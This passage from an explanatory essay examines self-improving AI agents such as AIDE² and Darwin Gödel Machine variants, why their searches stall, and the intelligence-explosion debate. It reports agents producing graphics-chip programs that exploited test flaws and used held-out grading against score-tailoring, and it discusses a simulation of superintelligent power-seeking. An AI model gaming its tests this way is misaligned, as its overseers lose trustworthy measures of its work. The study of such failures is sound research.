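The run without an archive always continued from the latest agent that could still edit code, even if that agent was worse than the one before. It therefore built on bad edits that a hill climber would have rejected, so its results don't show how badly hill climbing does. On Polyglot, the run ended at 14.0%, where it had begun.

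The greedy run is the real test of keep-if-better climbing, because it always branched from the best agent found so far. Simple climbing worked fairly well on SWE-bench, almost doubling the starting score, but the full system finished about ten percentage points higher. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times and it averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy score of 30.0% is well below its usual range. But they report only one greedy score per benchmark, so we don't know how much the greedy results vary.

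Removing the archive's wider choice of parents lowered performance about as much as removing the agents' ability to edit themselves. The version with a fixed editor and the full archive reached 39.0%, almost the same as the greedy version, which had self-editing but no choice of parents. Each feature seems to have contributed something that the other could not replace.

Some of the improvement carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The best agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well, solving 36.8% of Polyglot tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the first agent. A harness that is near a peak for one model can therefore be hardly better than its starting point for another.

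### AIDE²: keeping only the best

AIDE², which Weco AI presented in September 2026, is closer to the organizations in Levinthal's model. It has no archive to branch from. Each rewrite starts from the incumbent and replaces it only if it gets a higher grade. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this recursive self-improvement, meaning that each accepted version becomes the one that the next round edits.

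The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task, such as training a model or solving a scheduling problem, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. Because the budget is fixed, a new version of the research agent can't score higher just by spending more.

The research agent received one set of scores while it worked, and the outer loop graded it on data it never received. This made it harder for a version of the agent to win by tailoring its answers to the visible scores. The model weights were fixed in both loops. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran the research agent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ran the agent that rewrote it.

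In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The current version's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The outer loop kept only the best version of the research agent, but the rewrites it accepted made the agent keep several alternatives in its own search. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final version maintains five styles of solution, such as cautious or aggressive rewriting, and divides its attempts among them. Every five steps, it also takes its best solution and continues it in a different style.

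Some forms of diversity helped, but others did not. Across the three runs, the loop rejected both separate populations that occasionally exchange solutions and extra exploration whenever progress stalls, because each lowered the grade.

The final version also uses a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. On two benchmarks, the summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which left more of the budget for new attempts. This improvement has little to do with escaping local peaks.

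The same agent proposed the rewrites throughout, so the system did not become better at improving itself during the run. To test whether it could, Srikanth and colleagues separately put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's own agent, using three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The difference is far too small to favour either agent, but with three runs each the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

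### How many improvements would luck produce?

A search that never builds on its successes would also set new records, so seven accepted rewrites don't by themselves show a steady climb. A simple calculation, which Srikanth and colleagues don't make, shows how many records to expect from such a search.

Suppose that the grades of all 100 agents, the original and its 99 rewrites, are independent draws from the same distribution. The second agent then has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of new records after the first agent is

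1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

About 11% of such searches would produce seven or more acceptances. The three runs had seven, two and four acceptances, an average of 4.3. Some rewrites were too faulty to grade, which lowers the expected number slightly (to 4.0 with 80 graded agents, for example). The number of acceptances is therefore about what independent draws would produce, so it isn't enough by itself to show that the search was cumulative.

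The timing of the records is slightly more informative. If scores were independent draws, records would become rarer over time, and the last 50 agents would set about 0.7 on average. In the main run they set two, at steps 63 and 85, which is more than expected but not very unusual.

Scores on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the agent, are better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues compared four agents on four held-out benchmarks, all scored so that higher is better.

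| Benchmark | Original | Step 47 | Step 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final version beat the original on every benchmark, by 2.6 to 7.4 times the standard error of the difference. If the seven acceptances had resulted only from lucky grades, these gains should have been close to zero. The improvement extended to weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used for selection.

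The agents also became less likely to exploit flaws in a test. On a separate set of tasks, they had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. Some of their programs looked fast on their own but lost most of the gain, or crashed, when the researchers used them to train a real model. This happened in 55% of cases for the original agent and 32% for the final one.

These results show that the final agent is better than the original, but not that it got there by accumulating improvements, because a single excellent rewrite would also do well on held-out tasks. The version from step 85 is clearly better than the one from step 47 on the programming contests, by 2.8 standard errors, and about the same on the other three benchmarks. This is some evidence that the agent kept improving in the second half of the run, but most of the measurable gain had arrived by step 47.

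A better test would have the outer agent rewrite the original 99 separate times, never building on an earlier rewrite. If the best rewrite scored close to 0.778, accumulating changes would have added little. Srikanth and colleagues report no such run, which would presumably cost about as much as the run they did report.

### Other ways to change the search

Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine keep its archive but change how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, changes how the search chooses a parent. It judges a potential parent by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

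Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solved 60 of 180, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its descendants solved 108 of 180. If both had the same number of working offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to pick A for its higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to pick B, because B and its descendants together solved 55% of their tasks, compared with 37.5% for A and its descendants. Counting descendants' results helps with a problem that Levinthal and Posen found in markets, where current performance can be a poor guide to where a search will lead. But a new agent has no descendants to count, so a mediocre one still needs some luck to be picked.

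Liu and colleagues' own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, changes what the agent sees before each edit to its code. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. This one can also show the agent its attempts at two different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or another agent's attempt at the same task. In the second case, the agent has to work out what the other did better and adapt the idea to its own code. Because the system doesn't splice the two programs together, it avoids some of the damage that recombination can do.

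Liu and colleagues compared the two systems using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, again with fixed weights. Each system had 200 task evaluations and 24 edits.

| | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The difference on SWE-bench is only three tasks, but it is much larger on Polyglot. The Mendel system reached 74.6% on Polyglot without comparisons between agents and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. Both kinds of comparison seem to matter, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

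Their theoretical argument assumes an additive landscape, equivalent to K = 0 in the NK model, which has no lower peaks to get stuck on. The theory supports the claim that better information speeds up a climb, but it can't explain how a search would leave a low peak.

These searches hold the model's weights fixed, and the starting scores show how much improvement that leaves out. With the newer model, the unimproved agent already solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had solved with an older model after 80 iterations. The task samples differ, and the two starting agents may too, but the size of the gap suggests that a newer model can raise scores more than a long search for a better harness. A better harness can also matter more than the choice of model. In one of Srikanth and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on the programming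 contests with the final AIDE² harness, while the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original harness.

According to Srikanth and colleagues, a system called HyperAgents goes further than the others because it can also rewrite the routine that proposes its rewrites. Changing that routine changes which designs are one step away, which could free the search from a local peak or, if the new routine is worse, could make good designs harder to reach. Lenat wanted EURISKO to have the same ability, but its edits to its own control code never worked.

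People still choose the test that decides which program is better, and none of these changes affects it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, found that nearly all the research improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator.

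## Why a self-improvement run stops improving

After step 6, AIDE² rejected 21 rewrites in a row before accepting one at step 28. A flat stretch like this is weak evidence of a local peak. The model may be proposing the same few changes repeatedly, a noisy test may be hiding real improvements, or something the search can't change may be holding the score down.

A run can also stop improving because its search has succeeded. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 161 runs in which language models searched for better molecules, faster programs for graphics chips, or small sets of nodes that represent a whole network. A run counted as clearly stuck if it ended far below a known solution, stopped improving with at least 30% of its budget left, and had narrowed to a few design ideas. About 55% of the runs met all three conditions, and another 23% showed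 weaker signs of the same failure.

As a control, the researchers had the model choose four dolphins from a network of 62. There are only 557,845 possible choices, so the best one is known. None of the 25 runs on this problem counted as stuck, because on average they ended within about 5% of the lowest possible error.

### A local peak

If a run is on a true local peak, it should stay there no matter how many nearby changes it tries. Runs from different starting points should also end at different heights, because they climb different hills.

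*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) found that results can vary widely even from the same start. In each of ten runs, the model Qwen3-8B rewrote a program 512 times, keeping a new version only if it was better. In one task, the program had to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. A score of 1 matched the best published arrangement.

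One run reached a score of 0.95. Another adopted a program at step 46 that scored 0.26, and none of the next 466 rewrites beat it. One scored slightly lower, and the other 465 scored zero because they placed at least one point outside the triangle. This is close to what we would expect at a local peak. The successful run's program treated the triangle's edges as strict limits, tried 100 starting arrangements and used a smoother measure of the smallest triangle formed by the points. Turning the stuck program into this one probably required several changes at once.

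A better design can also lose its first comparison because its first version is poor. Ran and colleagues tracked each new approach a model tried while writing programs for graphics chips. If the first version was faster than the incumbent, the model usually wrote dozens more programs using that approach. If it was slower, the model made only a handful of further attempts. The human experts' approach almost always started out slower than the incumbent. This resembles a competency trap, although the data don't show that the slow start caused the neglect.

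Different final heights don't prove that the runs are on local peaks. Another of Xing and colleagues' tasks was to pack 26 circles into a square. One run spent 437 steps on programs that laid the circles out in rows, and its score stayed at 0.82 for the last 110 steps. Then the model proposed a program that called a standard numerical optimizer, and the score jumped to 0.98. Another run had made the same kind of change at step 13. The slower run had been one rewrite away from a much better program that the model hadn't yet proposed.

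### Repeated proposals

A model that has stopped finding improvements may have tried many different changes and found them all worse, or it may have tried the same few changes many times.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied repetition by having a language model edit a small program 300 times in a row. Every valid edit replaced the previous program, whether or not it was better, so any lack of variety had to come from the editing. They used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains of edits. They also compared the programs' structures, ignoring details such as whether a command turned left or right.

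In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the edits returned to a structure that had already appeared. The median chain visited about 10 structures. A classical mutation program, which replaces a random part of the code with new random code, started from the same programs and visited about 143 structures per chain. The language therefore allows many more structures than the median chain visited.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected how many structures the model visited in 300 edits. The average was 1.7 when the instruction asked for a small mutation and 140 when it asked for exploratory modifications, almost as many as with random mutation. The number also varied between models, from one chain by Claude Sonnet 4 that never left its first structure to one by GPT-5 Mini with reasoning that visited 225. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt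 in this comparison, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

The experiment used a toy language with 17 commands for steering an agent around a grid, and the results may not carry over to ordinary programming languages. The model also received only the current program, so it couldn't detect that it was repeating itself, but systems that rewrite their own code often give the model some history.

But history can also hurt. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) explains why with Bayes' rule:

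P(best program | history) / P(best program) = P(history | best program) / P(history)

Showing a model earlier programs makes it less likely to write the best program if the earlier ones look unlike anything that would accompany it. For example, a prompt full of programs that place circles in rows might make a model less likely to write a numerical optimizer. In a test with Qwen3-8B, two systems that showed the model earlier programs did worse than asking the same model for a new program each time.

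Repetition is easy to miss because the text of the proposals can keep changing. In Ran and colleagues' runs on graphics chips, the ten fastest programs at the end of a run usually all used the same basic approach, though for three of the four main models the code still differed considerably. Detecting repetition therefore requires counting distinct approaches as well as distinct programs.

A more direct check is to give the same design to a different proposer and leave the test unchanged. If the new proposer soon finds an improvement, the old one was the problem. Making the original proposer more random is a weaker check. Ran and colleagues tried more random sampling, web searches and pairs of models in 65 runs on molecules, and 74% of them still showed signs of being stuck.

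### Luck in the test

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its instruction, and the best one replaces the current one if it scores higher on a small, fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang use another 600 held-out items to check whether accuracy has really improved.

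The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. When most proposed changes are harmful, many apparent improvements are just luck.

Suppose an incumbent and four rewrites would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and the test has 16 questions. Each gets eight right on average, but the highest score among the four rewrites is about ten on average, or 63%. If the incumbent got eight, the loop records a gain of about 13 percentage points, although no rewrite is better than the incumbent.

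If the lucky rewrite has become the incumbent and the model proposes an instruction that is really better, with an accuracy of 60%, the new instruction has to get at least 11 items right to replace it. The chance of that is 33%. If the incumbent had scored eight, the new instruction would have needed only nine, and its chance would have been 72%. With 256 test items, the best of four equal rewrites would score only about 53%, and the better instruction would beat it about 98% of the time. These figures treat each score as independent, but the scores of real rewrites tested on the same items are partly correlated.

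Hu and Tang found overstatements of about this size in experiments they had planned in advance. Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On one task, sorting messages from bank customers, the average reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, even though held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

It's less clear how often an incumbent with a lucky score blocks a real improvement, a possible mechanism that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate its effect. In an experiment with three runs, drawing new test items in every round did not increase the final gain. There may also have been few real improvements to block. Late in the runs, 14% of rewrites seemed to help by less than two points, too little to distinguish from no effect even with 600 items.

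Xing and colleagues describe a likely case of lock-in. In a task of spreading 16 points evenly, one run accepted a program at step 8 and then rejected every proposal for the remaining 504 steps. The program used a randomized optimizer, so its score depended partly on chance, and every later proposal had to beat that recorded score in a single attempt.

The obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change, but a stricter rule also rejects more real improvements. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with greedy acceptance, the ordinary keep-if-better rule, using 16 test items:

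- A test of statistical significance gave up 7 and 12 points of held-out accuracy on question classification with two different models.
- A rule that chose a winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average.
- A rule that used earlier runs to estimate how often rewrites help ended 2.1 points behind.

The last two differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed an overall benefit. Using more test items worked better on question classification, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 14 points with 16 items to 24 points with 256 items. Using more items made no clear difference on school mathematics.

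Larger systems have the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large early gain in an AlphaEvolve run partly to lucky training runs. The researchers reduced this noise by averaging several runs of each design.

To check for noise, a researcher can rescore the starting design and the incumbent on items the search has never used. Hu and Tang found that 64 such items remove the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. Also rescoring the rejected designs would show whether the loop had missed a real improvement.

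### A limit outside the search

Sometimes a run stops improving because its test can't measure any further gains. Hu and Tang used GEPA, a program that improves prompts, on school mathematics problems that the model already solved 95% of the time, and accuracy on held-out problems did not rise. A model this accurate has a 44% chance of getting every item right on a 16-item test. Once it does, no rewritten prompt can score higher, so a loop that accepts only higher-scoring prompts would stop there permanently.

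The model's fixed weights can also limit the search. Xing and colleagues used the same search procedure with two models of similar size. When placing points in a triangle, Qwen3-8B reached an average score of 0.67 with the best division of its attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.25.

When one model both rewrites an instruction and follows it, either role could limit the improvement. Hu and Tang separated the two roles by having a larger model write instructions for the smallest one. The gain on question classification rose to 26 to 33 points, up from 14 to 24 when the small model wrote its own. The small model could therefore use better instructions than it could write.

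Ran and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave models hints. After 40% of the budget for finding molecules had been used, they told each model an idea behind the best known solutions without revealing the molecules. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, matching the best known molecule. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve on average. It seems that DeepSeek had lacked the idea, while the other two couldn't make good use of it.

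Training the weights during the search, as *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* proposes, could raise this kind of limit, but the feedback used for training may impose a new one. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), models that train on their own judgements improve at first but level off below what they could reach with outside answers. If a model rewards itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, its performance can collapse after long training.

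If self-improvement runs stop because they share a limit, such as the same model or test, they tend to reach about the same performance from different starting points. Runs on a landscape with one peak would also do this, so the clearest sign of a shared limit is that progress resumes when someone changes the model or the test.

### Language models on NK landscapes

On an NK landscape, the experimenter knows every score and can see why a search fell short. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a landscape with N = 4 parts and K = 1. Each part had 20 possible states, so there were 160,000 possible designs, and the best scored 8.76. The models had 60 noisy measurements, each of which they could use to test a new design or retest an earlier one. At the end, they had to choose a single design.

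All five models did worse than a simple scripted rule that tried neighbours of its best design and used about a quarter of its measurements to measure designs again. The models' final choices averaged between 7.62 and 7.76, compared with 7.87 for the rule. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats. They chose well among the designs they had tried, but had tried too few. People in Billinger and colleagues' NK experiments made nearly the opposite mistake, moving on too soon.

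Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule but repeated only 14% of its measurements, so it often chose a design because of one lucky reading. Its final score was almost the same as those of the models that repeated too many measurements.

The three models that often repeated measurements explored more and found better designs when given a list of untried neighbours. Giving them a summary of their earlier readings hardly changed how much they repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost performance by choosing the wrong design, and replacing its last round of measurements with repeats of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of that loss.

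This landscape has little interdependence (K = 1), so the experiment provides little evidence about escaping local peaks. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas, 2026) used more rugged landscapes, with N = 50 and K = 2. At each step, the search changes a chosen number of parts at random and keeps the result if it is no worse. Claude Sonnet 4 received a table showing how often changes of each size had helped at each level of fitness. It then wrote a program that chose how many parts to change at each step.

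After 10,000 steps, the search guided by this program reached an average fitness of 0.739 across 15 landscapes. Always changing five parts gave 0.726, and always changing one gave 0.704. The gain is modest, but the guided search scored highest on all 15 landscapes. The gain depended on the measured table, since a program written from a general description alone did worse than the simple rules.

Another test had a valley that the search could cross only by changing two particular parts at once. The standard adaptive rules tested take smaller steps when progress stops, and they failed in all 100 runs. The guided search crossed the valley every time. Smaller steps make sense near the top of a smooth hill, but at the edge of this valley they kept the search from crossing.

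### Hopping between basins

If a run really is on a local peak, it has to reach another basin of attraction. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, do this with basin hopping, an established method for problems with many local peaks. A language model writes three functions, which create a starting solution, improve a solution and disturb a solution. The search then works as follows:

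1. It creates several starting solutions, improves each one and keeps the best.
2. It disturbs that solution, strongly at first and more gently in later attempts.
3. It improves the disturbed solution as far as it can.
4. It keeps the result if it is at least as good as the best so far, and returns to step 2.

Ordinary hill climbing would evaluate the disturbed solution immediately and usually reject it, whereas basin hopping evaluates it only after trying to improve it. At 000, for example, the furniture maker would reject every two-part change using ordinary hill climbing. But steepest climbing from any of the three resulting designs leads to the global peak, 111.

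Kravatskiy and colleagues tested the method on packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The larger hexagon's side averaged 3.9261 over three runs, compared with 3.9309 when the model had to write the whole search program itself. The best run reached 3.9245, shorter than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. Many starts without hopping gave 3.9282, and hopping from a single start gave 3.9269, so both parts of the method contributed. The search found two good packings with quite different structures, which suggests that the landscape has several deep basins.

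These hops move between packings, not between versions of an AI system. A self-improving system could use the same method on its own code, but it would need a new series of rewrites and tests after each hop to find out whether the hop had helped.

Other remedies keep more than one line of search available. *PACEvolve* (2026) backtracks when a search has committed too heavily to small refinements. Xing and colleagues divide a fixed number of attempts among ten runs, giving more to the runs that look promising. On the triangle task, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.68 to 0.87 with the same 512 attempts. This method would work less well if early scores were a poor predictor of each run's final score.

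### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could start with the incumbent from a stopped run and its last 50 rejected rewrites, and proceed in this order:

1. Score all of them on several hundred new test items. Compare the best rejected rewrite with the incumbent on a second new set, because the best of 50 noisy scores is partly luck again.
2. Keep the incumbent and the larger test, but ask for 100 changes each from another model, a human programmer and a program that makes random edits.
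3. Start ten new runs from different designs, using all of these proposers, and compare their final held-out scores.
4. Run the incumbent with a stronger model, or on a harder test, and see whether the search starts improving again.

| Cause | Rejected rewrites on new items | Other proposers | Runs from different designs | Stronger model or harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local peak | still worse | no improvement | different heights | may or may not help |
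| Repeated proposals | still worse | improvement | heights vary less with more proposers | may or may not help |
| Noise | at least one is better | may find improvements | heights vary less with a larger test | a harder test may not help |
| Fixed limit | no better | no improvement | similar heights | progress resumes |

The order matters because noise would distort all the later comparisons. The last step can't replace the third, because a stronger model changes the scores of all the designs and might also free the search from a local peak. A run can also stall for several reasons at once, in which case fixing one would reveal the next.

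The ten new runs would take the most running time. One run of AIDE² took eight days, so ten would take 80. Without them, a developer could still detect noise and repeated proposals, but could not tell a local peak from the best design available.

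## Does ruggedness count against an intelligence explosion? The argument from 1965 to 2026

The programs that have rewritten their own code so far improved for a while and then slowed down or stopped. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted something very different for machines that far surpass people at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, and notes that the argument relies on repetition, with each machine designing a better one.

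Levinthal's firms suggest an objection to Good, which rests on three premises:

- The space of AI designs is rugged for the changes an AI system is able to make.
- The system improves only by making such changes and keeping those that score better.
- Becoming more capable neither widens the range of changes it can make nor smooths the space.

Self-improvement would then end on a local peak, but that would count against an explosion only if the peak were low. A system that stopped far above human ability would still have fulfilled most of Good's prediction.

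### What the sceptics argue

None of the three sceptics discussed here makes exactly this argument, although two come close. François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes it at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory line's output. He also argues that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, and that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. His main evidence is science, which uses its own discoveries to make further ones. He says physics still advanced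 only about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century.

The conveyor belt illustrates interdependence, but not a local peak. A faster belt brings no gain until the rest of the line speeds up, but it does no harm either, so a factory could upgrade its equipment one piece at a time. The furniture maker at 000, however, is worse off after changing any one thing alone. Chollet also expects civilization to keep improving its tools at a roughly steady pace, whereas a search stops at a local peak.

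The software engineer Steve Newman argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) that diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on manufacturing and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover its investment and can't use the savings to fund ever faster research. Newman expects AI research to run into similar limits, because even a huge workforce of AI researchers would have to share limited computing power for experiments.

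Newman comes closer to describing ruggedness in a footnote. He writes that as models become more complex, it gets harder to find improvements that don't interfere with existing optimizations, and engineers have to retune the system after each change. A high K has this effect in the NK model. But Newman offers it as one of several reasons why progress becomes more expensive, and he leaves open whether superhuman AI researchers could overcome them all.

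The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt, and local peaks are not among them:

- An explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Growth eventually runs into limits on resources and the laws of physics.
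- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from several fields. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. A better angler would still face the same pond, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem.

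Research can slow down like this without any local peaks. Suppose a design has 100 independent parts (K = 0), and 50 of them are in their worse state. A search that tries parts at random needs two trials on average to find an improvement. With ten parts left to improve it needs ten trials, and with one left it needs 100. The records Thorstad cites could therefore come from smooth landscapes or rugged ones.

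The difference matters because extra effort can make up for diminishing returns. Thorstad discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. Recalcitrance rises as ideas get harder to find, but enough extra effort can keep progress going. On a local peak, recalcitrance is infinite for one-step changes, so more effort of the same kind achieves nothing.

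### Seeing across a valley

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that evolution never gave animals wheels or steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads there, yet human engineers build cars and skyscrapers. He also shows why evolution has trouble with large changes. If an adaptation needs ten parts and each is present in half the population, only about one individual in 1,000 has all ten, which is too rare for selection to favour the parts. An engineer who understands why the parts belong together can install them all at once.

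The furniture maker could do the same. A manager who knew that made-to-order products, craftsmen and a showroom support one another could adopt all three at once instead of testing them separately. The firm would then move from 000 to 111 without passing through the valley between them.

Yudkowsky also refers to his earlier *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which draws on the evolution of the human brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection enlarges the brain only if the benefit outweighs the extra energy use. Human ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years, and he infers that extra brain tissue became more valuable as the brain's "software" improved. Brain size and software would then be complements, which in Rahmandad's model produce landscapes with few peaks. This suggests that at least one long uphill route to greater intelligence existed. It is weaker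 evidence that such routes are common, because only a species that had found one could study the question.

His other main example is the game of Go. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, learned partly from records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. This suggests that human players had been stuck on a local peak and a fresh start led to a higher one, although AlphaGo Zero may instead have climbed further up the same hill, since it could play far more games than any person. Every game of Go also ends with a clear winner, whereas a change to an AI system may take months to evaluate.

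The reply refutes the claim that a landscape which traps blind search must also trap an intelligent designer. On some NK landscapes, though, even a designer with the complete contribution tables has no known way to find the best design quickly. AI developers also have no theory of neural networks comparable to the one engineers use to calculate whether a skyscraper will stand before they build it. They usually have to train a network to find out how good it is.

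### The NK model in the takeoff debate

No published work appears to apply the NK model to an AI system's search through its own designs. The closest is *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), which uses the model to examine whether a superintelligent system could gain overwhelming power within weeks. Each of the landscape's 100 parts represents a hypothesis about the world. An agent tests a hypothesis by switching the corresponding part and accepts it if fitness rises. Accepting a hypothesis can make others testable. Some simulations include up to nine useless hypotheses for every real one.

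Intelligence in this model is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the hypothesis that would raise fitness most, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses would raise fitness, a test succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)r

Luuk calls an agent with β = 0.9 superintelligent and one with β = 0.1 regular. The superintelligent agent's tests succeed 1.7 times as often as the regular agent's when half the hypotheses are productive, 4.8 times as often when a tenth are, and never more than nine times as often. In the simulations, it finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

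Greater intelligence also cannot shorten the time each test takes. When a test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might, even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick. Luuk concludes that controlling what AI systems can do and know matters more for safety than limiting their intelligence.

The ceiling of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, so it depends on the numbers chosen to represent the two agents. The simulations also compare how long agents take to finish, not how high they get. An agent never retests a rejected hypothesis, although later changes could make it useful, so it may stop before it reaches a local peak.

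Most importantly, intelligence in the model is fixed and only helps an agent choose among single changes. On a local peak no single change helps, so the most intelligent agent is as stuck as the least intelligent one. The model therefore assumes that greater intelligence doesn't widen the range of possible changes. Yudkowsky disputes this.

### Is the space rugged for the changes that matter?

The measurements so far don't show that the landscape of AI designs is rugged enough to trap a self-improving AI on a local peak, although architectures look more rugged than weights or training settings. Nobody has measured what happens when architecture, data and training method all change together.

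The history of AI offers some indirect evidence that the landscape of AI designs is not extremely rugged. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year, or roughly 59,000 over a decade. It attributes most of this to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. On an extremely rugged landscape, an improvement to one design would often have hurt the next, and the gains would not have accumulated so steadily.

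This record has the same weakness as industrial cost curves. Developers keep the changes that combine well and forget the others, and a laboratory that gets stuck can adopt a rival's approach, so the field can progress steadily even if many individual searches have stopped. Human researchers also chose most of these changes, and an AI system might have proposed different ones.

### Does improvement come only from small design changes?

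A keep-if-better loop such as AIDE² fits this premise closely, but the AI industry as a whole doesn't. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and spending on it 2.5-fold, in addition to the threefold gain from better algorithms. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year. If the search for better algorithms stopped, effective compute would still grow 3.75-fold a year for as long as investors kept increasing their spending.

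AI systems can also improve through the data they produce. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by learning from its own games, with no change to its design. Genewein and colleagues add that groups of AI agents could become more capable by dividing up work and specializing, as human societies did.

A local peak in the space of designs would therefore not stop AI from improving. But Good predicted an explosion because he expected machines to become better designers. Growth that depended on larger budgets could be very fast without confirming his argument, and it would slow when the budgets stopped growing.

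### Does a better designer get wider moves?

The argument depends most on whether a peak for one generation of AI is also a peak for the next. It need not be, because a more capable model may propose a combination of changes that a weaker one never would.

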